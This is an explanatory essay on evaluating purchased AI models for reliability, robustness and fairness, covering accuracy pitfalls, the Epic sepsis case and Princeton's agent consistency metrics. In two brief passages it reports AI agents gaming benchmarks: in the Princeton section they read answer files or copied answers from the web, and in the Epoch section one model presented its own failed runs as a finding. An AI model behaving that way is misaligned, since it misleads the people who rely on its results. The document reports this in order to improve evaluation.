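# Judging a Purchased AI Model on Reliability, Robustness and Fairness

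## What a buyer of an AI model receives and can test

An artificial intelligence model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals buy models that read scans, and banks buy models that score loan applications. Firms of every kind now buy language models, which produce text and code on request, and agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Most of these organisations could not train a model themselves, so they depend on a supplier both for the model and for information about its quality.

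The supplier usually gives the buyer one percentage, the model's accuracy, which is the share of test cases the model got right. In *Marketplace for AI Models* (2020), Kumar, Finley and colleagues outlined an online exchange where developers would sell trained models. They wrote that accuracy had been the main measure of a delivered model, but that reliability, robustness and fairness now mattered as well. A buyer can partly measure all of these, and how much depends first on the form in which the model arrives.

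### Three forms of delivery

Buyers of AI models usually pay for some degree of access. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence Model Marketplace* (2025) notes that a sale in this market does not transfer ownership to the buyer, and that developers often try to keep control over distribution.

The most open form in which a buyer can receive a model is a file of weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output for a given input. With a copy on its own computers, the buyer can run the same test a year later on exactly the same model, train the model further on its own records (fine-tuning), or trace what happens inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access that outside auditors get. It calls this kind white-box access and distinguishes it from "outside-the-box" access, which covers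 the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results. The weights file includes none of these, so the buyer may still be unable to find out whether the seller's test cases were also in the training data. If they were, the advertised accuracy partly measures memorization.

A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and the buyer sends it requests over a network and gets answers back. Casper and colleagues call this black-box access. The buyer can run test cases, write hostile inputs by hand, and use automated attacks that need only the model's answers. Attacks that use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, require access to the model's internals, as does most research into why a model gave a particular answer. Some providers also return the probabilities behind each answer, which allows a few more techniques.

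Repeating a test on a hosted model is easy, but the result is harder to interpret because the provider may have changed the model since the last test. Unless the provider uses special hardware that can prove which program it ran, the buyer has only the provider's word for which model answered. The buyer may also be testing through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to the companies that run the models. Several companies may run the same model, and according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, each request goes to one picked at random, with the better performers getting most of the traffic. Two identical test questions may therefore go to different companies unless the buyer overrides this default.

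A finished product, such as a scan reader, a recruitment tool or a customer-service agent, combines a model with the vendor's instructions, filters, cut-off scores and screen. The buyer can change whatever settings the vendor exposes and can usually see only the final result. Casper and colleagues consider this a real drawback because a tester cannot examine an input or output filter separately from the model. However, the final result is what affects the buyer's staff and customers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats query access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because it shows how the whole system behaves and requires little technical skill.

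Some arrangements fall between these forms. On AWS Marketplace, the software store run by Amazon's cloud business, a purchased model can run inside the buyer's own cloud account with no network connection. AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI* explains that the seller cannot see the buyer's data and the buyer cannot open or copy the model's files. This works fairly well for testing because, although the buyer gets only black-box access, it can use confidential records, which are often its most relevant test cases. In December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres, though having the machine on the premises does not in itself let a buyer look inside the model.

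Casper and colleagues give three reasons to worry when a buyer can only send queries to a model. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so queries can miss rare failures and deliberately planted ones. A developer who knows the test can tune the model to pass it. And a model can pass a simple statistical check for discrimination while its reasoning stays biased. These are strong objections if the aim is to rule out the worst case. But a buyer more often wants to know how frequently the model will be wrong on ordinary work, and for whom. Queries can measure much of this, provided the buyer uses its own test cases and keeps them private.

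### Sellers, marketplaces and testers

The seller may be the developer or a company that hosts someone else's model. Buyers often go through a marketplace, a platform that lists models from several sellers. Any of these parties may hire an outside tester, who did not build the model, to check it.

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found 24 model marketplaces, including those still in development, and none of the open ones listed more than 24 models. OpenRouter now advertises more than 500 models from over 80 providers. AWS Marketplace added a section for AI agents and tools in July 2025. A year later the section had more than 3,400 listings, according to Albertson (2026) in *Software growth*, part of a series produced jointly with AWS.

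Such a listing gives a buyer limited information. AWS's *Requirements and best practices for creating machine learning products* requires the seller of a ready-trained model to describe the training data, list known limitations and summarise performance on validation data (cases held back from training). The sample wording gives a single accuracy percentage on a named dataset. The checklist does not include results by group of people or results on altered inputs. A free trial of 14 to 30 days is optional. AWS also sells algorithms that the buyer must train on its own data. The performance requirement does not apply to these, since no finished model exists yet.

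The buyer may be an AI agent. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that companies can now give an agent a budget and let it choose and pay for software, with rules for which purchases go to a human. The article also describes agents that check a vendor's security documents requirement by requirement, which used to take weeks. These checks are useful, but they don't test the vendor's model.

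### When the seller knows more than the buyer

Economists call this situation information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer does not. The classic account is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose title uses American slang for bad cars. Owners of used cars know whether theirs is a lemon and buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

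The damage is easiest to see with two qualities, as in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001). Suppose, using invented prices, that half the models for sale are good and half are bad. A good one is worth $100,000 to a buyer, and its seller will not accept less than $70,000. A bad one is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and its seller would take $10,000. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell and everyone would gain. Since they cannot, a sensible buyer will offer at most the average value, $60,000. At that price the sellers of good models leave. Buyers realise that only bad models remain and offer $20,000 at most. If fewer than 37.5% of the models were bad, the average value would be above $70,000 and the sellers of good models would stay.

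The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own example, where the market disappears even though each car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value each car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners whose cars have a quality of *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so nobody buys at any price.

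A seller of AI models has less reason than a used-car seller to withhold a good product it already has, because copying a model costs almost nothing. I expect the harm from hidden quality to come earlier, when a developer decides whether to pay for better data and more testing that buyers will not be able to see. Akerlof begins by pointing out that when buyers judge by a market-wide statistic, the reward for quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, so each seller has an incentive to offer something worse. A seller may also announce one quality and deliver another. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game.

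A developer that tested its scan reader in one country may also not know how well it will work on another hospital's patients. This does less harm to the market, which fails because sellers withhold what they do know. Akerlof notes that when both sides share the same estimate of quality, trade still takes place at a price that reflects the estimate.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on buyers' behaviour with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could hand any of them to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw accuracy labels, which were high for every good system and a third of the lemons.

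Compared with no information, the label raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions when three of the ten systems were lemons and by about 24 when six were, at 30 coins per correct answer. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Much of this decline is because a labelled system is less likely to be good when there are more lemons. A system labelled highly accurate has a 7 in 8 chance of being good with three lemons, 2 in 3 with six, and only 1 in 4 with nine. A separate group faced nine lemons with full information and could identify the good system every time, but still handed over only 58% of their decisions. The experiment fixed the price and had no live sellers, so it could not show whether good sellers would leave the market.

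Akerlof also described how markets respond to the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names give a disappointed buyer a way to retaliate, and licences certify a minimum of skill. A buyer with its own test cases can address the problem more directly by testing the model.

### Counting right and wrong answers

When a model gives yes/no answers, each test case has one of four outcomes. For example, an insurer might use 1,000 claims whose true status it already knows to test a model that flags claims as fraudulent.

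| | Model flags the claim | Model passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives | 100 |
| Honest | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the model got right, (70 + 855) / 1,000, or 92.5%. The true positive rate is the share of fraudulent claims the model caught, 70 / 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims it flagged, 45 / 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, 70 / 115, or about 61%.

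Each rate divides by a different total. An honest customer cares about the false positive rate, while the investigator who opens the flagged files cares about precision and will find that nearly four in ten of those files involve no fraud. Many models produce a score, and someone sets the cut-off above which a case counts as a yes. Lowering the cut-off catches more fraud but also flags more honest customers. In a finished product, the vendor may have already set the cut-off.

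To fill in the table, the buyer has to collect cases with known answers. When a language model writes a letter or a program, the output is not a yes or no, so a person or another program must first judge whether each output is acceptable.

### Reliability, robustness and fairness

A reliable model gives results of the same quality on repeated use under the same conditions, its confidence matches its actual success rate, and its failures are limited in severity. A fraud model that flags a claim on Monday and passes the identical claim on Tuesday is unreliable, and so is one that reports 90% confidence but is right only half the time.

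Robustness is a model's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those of the original test. The fraud model is not robust if it makes many more errors once customers start sending phone photographs instead of clean scans.

The kind of fairness a test can measure is how evenly a model's errors or favourable decisions are spread across groups of people. If most of the 45 honest customers flagged in the table were over seventy, that group's false positive rate could be far above 5%.

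Authors distinguish reliability, robustness and fairness in different ways. Some count robustness as part of reliability, and some call a system reliable when they mean that people can trust it in every respect. Erlei and colleagues list reliability alongside safety and fairness, then write of "broadly reliable" systems when discussing whether accuracy carries over to real use. That is close to robustness, which they say their study does not cover. OpenRouter measures reliability by how often requests fail because of the provider, so a company could score perfectly even if every answer it returned was wrong. Kumar and colleagues name all three qualities without defining any. A buyer comparing two sellers' reliability figures should ask each seller what it counted.

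## Why accuracy alone misleads a buyer

Accuracy weights all test cases equally, and all mistakes equally. This makes the figure easy to advertise and compare, but it causes several of the problems described below. The others come from the test cases, which the seller usually chooses.

### Rare outcomes

Suppose 10,000 people have a screening scan and 200 of them, or 2%, have the disease. A program that answers "no" every time is right about the 9,800 healthy people, so its accuracy is 98% even though it misses all 200 patients. A program that does analyze the scans might find 180 of the patients and wrongly flag 400 healthy people. It would get 9,580 cases right, for an accuracy of 95.8%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the first program.

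The program that always answers "no" has an accuracy equal to the share of negative cases. Compared with that program, each true positive adds one correct answer and each false positive takes one away:

accuracy = share of negative cases + (true positives − false positives) / all cases

A model is therefore more accurate than the constant "no" only if its precision is above 50%. The insurer's fraud model meets this condition, with 70 correct flags and 45 wrong ones, and its accuracy of 92.5% is 2.5 points above what the insurer would get by approving every claim. Many screening tools do not meet this condition but are still useful, because missing a real case can be much worse than checking a false alarm.

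Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the true positive rate and the share of negative cases the model clears. Always answering "no" scores 50%, and the scan reader scores about 93%. If a seller gives only plain accuracy, the buyer can ask what share of the test cases were positive and work out what a constant answer would have scored.

### Weak subgroups

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy in each subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's share of the test cases. Say a seller tested a scan reader on 950 adults and 50 children. It was right about 912 adults (96%) and 30 children (60%), so its overall accuracy was 94.2%. A rival that is 94% accurate for both groups looks slightly worse. In a hospital where 40% of the patients are children, the first model's accuracy would drop to 81.6% and the rival's would stay at 94%.

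A buyer can tell very little from overall accuracy about how poorly a model might perform on its weakest group. At 94.2% accuracy the model made 58 errors, and the test included only 50 children, so a model that was wrong about every child could have the same overall accuracy. A group's accuracy could be zero whenever the overall error rate is at least as large as the group's share of the test cases.

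A developer who works to raise overall accuracy also has no special reason to help the group the model does worst on. Fixing ten errors adds one point whether they concern adults or children, although fixing ten errors about children would halve the children's error rate. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025), a study of open-source AI projects, points out that leaderboards, which rank models by their average score on fixed tests, often conceal racial and gender biases for this reason.

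### What each error costs

The fraud model missed 30 fraudulent claims and flagged 45 honest ones per 1,000 claims. Suppose, with invented costs, that a missed fraud costs the insurer $5,000 and a needless investigation $200. The model's errors then cost $159,000. If the insurer lowers the cut-off, the model might catch 90 frauds instead of 70 and flag 135 honest claims instead of 45. Accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 85.5%, but the cost of errors would fall by about half, to $77,000.

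The best cut-off follows from the costs. Flagging a claim is worthwhile when the chance of fraud times $5,000 is more than the chance of honesty times $200. With these numbers the break-even point is a 3.8% chance of fraud. A cut-off chosen to maximise accuracy would sit at 50%, which is right only if the two errors cost the same. (Both calculations assume that the model's probabilities match the actual rates, which many models' do not.)

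The seller's advertised accuracy figure cannot reflect how serious each kind of error is, because that differs from one buyer to the next. Accuracy figures for language models have the same problem, although it is harder to see. If a tester marks each summary of a patient's record as acceptable or not, a summary that leaves out the patient's occupation and one that gives the wrong drug dose count equally as failures.

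### Different cases after the sale

Even a seller who tests honestly and carefully has usually used someone else's cases. Suppose the fraud model moves to an insurer where 1% of claims are fraudulent instead of 10%, and it still catches 70% of frauds and flags 5% of honest claims. Of 1,000 claims, it catches 7 of the 10 frauds and flags about 50 honest claims. Accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.8%, but precision drops from 61% to 12%, so the investigators spend most of their time on honest people.

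In practice the 70% and the 5% would change as well, because equipment, record-keeping and customers vary from place to place. The seller and the buyer may also disagree about which answers are correct. Such a disagreement was a large part of what went wrong with a product that hundreds of American hospitals used.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise as it develops. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that updates each hospital patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes.

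In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on the university's own patients. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified the stays in which sepsis had occurred, using public health criteria and diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs, and compared the results with the model's scores.

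The team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The team measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

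The study also counted alerts, using a score of 6 or higher as the cut-off. Its published totals are enough to fill in all four outcomes:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its accuracy works out at 79.6%, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 93.4%. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, since the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all the sepsis cases) who had not received antibiotics in time.

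Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between the advertised and measured results. Epic had used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and billing practice varies between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis "at the time it was recognized by clinicians", which is late for a warning. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, which a hospital that saw only the advertised AUC could not have known.

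The model did better in some other health systems than at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from outside tests of this version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is roughly what Epic had advertised. Conditions at Michigan also changed after the study period. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses said they were getting too many in the first weeks of COVID-19. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, though even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward.

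The results above are for the first version. Epic released a second in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it was trained on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had already tuned it. To compare the sites, they set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

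| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score | Alerts that were correct | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 82% | 96% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 86% | 94% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 93% | 96% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 95% | 98% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, and the results agree with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But at each one, plain accuracy would still rank it below a program that does nothing. Cut-offs also matter to a buyer, because Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases and would have caught fewer with Emory's 37.

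Some of the good results depend on how the testers counted. The AUCs in the table are for whole hospital visits. When the researchers judged every 15-minute score separately, and checked whether sepsis followed at any time in the stay, the AUCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Staff who wanted warnings of sepsis within the next 12 hours would have received 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

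In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Leaked test questions

A model that has memorised some of the test answers can outrank a better one. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of them right, along with 80% of the other 700. It scores 86%, but it will score about 80% on the buyer's new questions. A rival that never saw the questions and is right 84% of the time would rank second, even though it would be the better purchase.

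Developers train language models on much of the public web, so a benchmark posted online can end up in the training data by accident. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that developers also sometimes deliberately train models to do well on a particular benchmark, much as a school might coach pupils for one exam.

Chakraborti and colleagues add that developers enter many slightly different versions of a model on the same leaderboard. This raises the best score by luck alone. If 20 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take the same 500-question test and make unrelated errors, the best of them will typically score about 83%.

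Wrong labels in a test can reveal that a model was trained on the test's answers. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, cite an estimate that 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are wrong. A model that scores 98% on such a test must match many of the wrong labels. Either it was trained on the test's answers or the people who labelled its training data made the same errors. The score also means less than it seems to, since a model that labelled every item correctly would get 94%.

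### Equal scores, different behaviour

Modern models have so many adjustable numbers that many settings fit the test cases equally well, and training arrives at one of them partly by chance. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained several copies of a model in the same way, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The copies scored almost the same on held-back cases but differed much more on harder tests. For example, models that look for diabetic eye disease differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

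Two models that check photographs of moles for cancer could both score 95% in the seller's test, even if one relies on the shape of the mole and the other on the ruler that doctors in the seller's data often placed beside a suspicious mole. At a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler, the second model will flag nearly everyone. The seller's test could not reveal this difference because rulers and cancer appeared together in its photographs.

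When a seller updates a model by retraining it, the new version may match the old one's accuracy but fail on different cases, so the buyer's experience with the old version is a poor guide to the new one.

Buyers of language models often face this choice because the leading models score close together. In tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, as few as 3 percentage points separate the top 15 models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI has since used its own work to check what a near tie means.

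Epoch gives models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a chart. People grade each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the job over to the model. In the October 2026 round, Hong and colleagues found that the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements. They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1.

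In November, the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were again roughly tied on the index. But Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the graded work and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. A buyer with similar work who relied on the index and chose the cheaper model could have lost money.

Neither model met Epoch's standard on any task, and a result that is 82% acceptable still needs a person to find and fix the rest. The mistakes can also be hard to spot. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra limited output length so tightly in a pilot experiment that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

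The tasks come from one small organisation and cover five categories, and its own staff set the standard. A bank should not assume that Fable 5.2 would be 17 points ahead on loan files. The ranking could easily be reversed, and the bank will find out only by grading some of those files.

### Does accuracy predict the other qualities?

There is still a reasonable case for ranking candidate models by accuracy alone. Testing everything is expensive, and a more accurate model may well be better all round.

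In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of image models on cases like those in training and on cases that differed, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Accuracy usually fell on the second test, but the models that did better on the first test also did better on the second, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Where this pattern holds, the seller's accuracy figures are too high but still put the models in the right order.

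Higher ordinary accuracy does not always go with higher accuracy on changed data. The same paper found a weaker relationship for some artificially distorted images and for tissue slides used in cancer diagnosis. Teney and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the relationship can reverse, with the models that have the best ordinary accuracy doing worse on changed data. Sanyal and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that wrong labels together with irrelevant details in the data can be enough to cause this reversal.

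A buyer cannot tell in advance which pattern its own data will follow. It could find out by testing a few candidate models on its own cases, but those results would already be a better measure than the seller's accuracy figure.

All three papers compare accuracy with accuracy. Corso and colleagues asked about other qualities as well. They evaluated more than 500 image models on three tasks: recognising animal species, finding cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite pictures. Each model got a score for ordinary accuracy and four more:

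- how well it coped with somewhat different data
- how well it resisted images that someone had altered to fool it
- whether its confidence matched its success rate
- whether it could recognise inputs too unfamiliar to judge

The five scores were largely independent of one another, apart from a few links that seemed specific to one dataset. This fits underspecification, since training a model to do well on one measure does not determine how it does on the others. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that funded the work, says in its summary that almost every change to the training method improved one score at a time. For instance, training on slightly edited copies of the images affected how models handled somewhat different data but did not clearly improve their confidence estimates or ability to spot unfamiliar inputs.

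More accurate models were not generally worse in other ways, so a buyer can ask for accuracy and the other qualities together. But because these qualities were independent, a buyer can learn little about the others from a model's accuracy, and a model that does well on every quality the buyer has measured may still do poorly on one they have not.

A few methods improved several scores at once. The most promising was pre-training, in which a developer trains a model on a large general collection of data and then fine-tunes it for the job. Compared with training from scratch, it raised the average of the five scores by more than 10%, mostly by improving robustness, but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. A buyer choosing between a pre-trained model and one trained from scratch on accuracy alone would therefore have picked the less robust one.

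Pre-training also gives some support to the idea that better models are better all round. Nearly all of today's language models are pre-trained, so the products on sale probably already have some of the benefit. Corso and colleagues studied image classifiers, so their result may not fully carry over to language models, but the Epoch comparison suggests that it does at least in part.

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Moninder Singh and colleagues (2021) tested several types of model on several datasets and found that no type did well on every quality. A buyer therefore cannot ensure that a model does well on all of them by insisting on a particular type.

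High accuracy does not seem to be a sign of a careful developer. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 7,902 open-source projects on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and found that developers who published test results were also more likely to document their model's risks and limitations. But among the 789 projects that had competed on the site's main leaderboard for language models, higher-scoring models were less likely to come with this documentation.

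## Measuring reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. To estimate it, engineers need a definition of failure, a record of how much people used the system, and a description of the conditions.

Self-driving cars meet these requirements fairly well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analysed tests on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. It counted a failure each time a car left self-driving mode and measured use in miles. Failures per mile fell over the period at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed level at Zoox. They seemed to fall at Waymo too, but Waymo's monthly counts varied more than chance alone would explain. With that extra variation taken into account, the decline was too small to distinguish from zero. An insurer could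 track its fraud model in the same way by logging the model's mistakes and the number of claims it processed.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents fit this scheme badly. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. People can ask it to do almost anything, so there is no fixed set of demands from which to calculate a failure rate. The websites and software it relies on also keep changing. The Princeton University team therefore measured four things that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries already check: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether its confidence helps predict failure, how severe its failures are, and how well it copes with changed conditions. The team counts the last of these, robustness, as part of reliability.

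### How the Princeton team tested 15 models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation, and the agent's answer must match the reference answer. On τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works for an airline's customer service desk, where simulated customers ask it to book, change or cancel flights. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

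In the study, each agent attempted every task five times with identical instructions. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, failing tools and reformatted data to measure robustness. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the attempts for broken rules.

The team also had to repair its own test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the current scores, reports that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, and that some folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking. In many cases an agent went straight to a copy of the answers on the web. The team fixed all three problems before it published the final scores. It also added a missing component, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel file. A buyer who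 builds its own agent test can easily make similar mistakes, so it should keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them and read some of the agent's attempts.

### Consistency

Suppose an agent attempts a task several times and succeeds on a share *p* of the attempts. Its results vary most when *p* is one half. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². The study averages this over all tasks:

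outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

Two agents are both 60% accurate on a set of ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
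| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Chance of succeeding three times running on a random task | 60% | 21.6% |
| Chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts | 60% | 93.6% |

A seller who quotes the best of three attempts would make B look far better than A. A is the better purchase for most buyers, because they can find out which four kinds of task it fails and give those to someone else. B suits a buyer who can easily check each result and try again, such as a programmer with a good set of automatic tests. It doesn't suit an airline if the model has already refunded the wrong customer by the time anyone checks.

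A small number of attempts makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If B attempts each task five times, it will sometimes succeed on all five by luck, and its expected score is about 0.23 instead of 0.04. With three attempts it is 0.36. Princeton described the attempts it observed rather than estimating the underlying rates, so its scores are somewhat too high. A buyer can correct for this by multiplying a score's shortfall from 1 by *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of attempts per task. The number of attempts behind the published figures is a little uncertain. The tracker's τ-bench results for individual models fit 78 attempts per model, which would be three per task instead of five.

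The first version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, because of a statistical error that four outside readers spotted. It therefore measured the share of tasks on which all the attempts agreed, which is also useful to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used this version in *New Paper*, the article that announced the study, and reported scores of 30% to 75% for the 14 models they had tested by then. Under the corrected formula, the 15 models score from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks.

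Accuracy and consistency can change almost independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, got 33.2% of GAIA right, with an outcome consistency of 0.58. Its successor GPT-5.5, released four months later, got 62.8% right and scored 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. A score of 0.60 means that GPT-5.5 was right on some attempts and wrong on others for at least four questions in ten. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem and so vary more between attempts.

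The study also compares the steps that agents took across attempts. One measure covers how often an agent used each type of action, such as a web search or a database query, and another covers the order of the actions. Agents were much more consistent in their choice of actions than in the order. A changing order can matter to a buyer even when every attempt succeeds, because an auditor who has approved one sequence of steps may have to examine a different one the next day.

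The last consistency measure covers how much cost, time and the number of actions vary between runs. It divides the typical spread of each by its average, then averages the results and converts them to a score with an exponential function. A score of 1 means no spread, and 0.37 means the spread is as large as the average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a spread of about half the average. A buyer who pays by usage should budget from repeated runs, since the cost of a single run could be far from the average.

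### Why identical runs differ

A conventional classifier gives an input practically the same score every time. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. Above zero, the model picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

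The Princeton team set the temperature to zero wherever it could and still saw mixed results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not offer this setting, so some of their variation is ordinary random choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes another cause. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to ten quadrillion and then subtracting ten quadrillion gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then change too.

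The answer a buyer gets can thus depend on how busy the provider is. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs, and supplies a code that helps them notice when its system has changed. Providers can avoid the rounding problem with specially written routines, which make some systems' outputs identical to the last bit. A buyer who needs repeatable answers, perhaps to explain a decision to a regulator, can ask whether a provider offers this.

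*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift between processors, batch sizes and models. The shifts were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Different models had similar amounts of this noise. Answers therefore vary more when several continuations have similar probabilities, and longer answers have more tokens that could change. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out differently, 86% of 2,000-token answers would differ somewhere, though many of the changes would be harmless.

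Outcome consistency counts only success and failure, so it misses some changes that a buyer would care about. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question still scores 1. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare the chosen letters, and found that small models often changed their answers between repetitions. A buyer can do the same for any task with a short answer by recording how often the answers match as well as how often they are right.

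### Confidence

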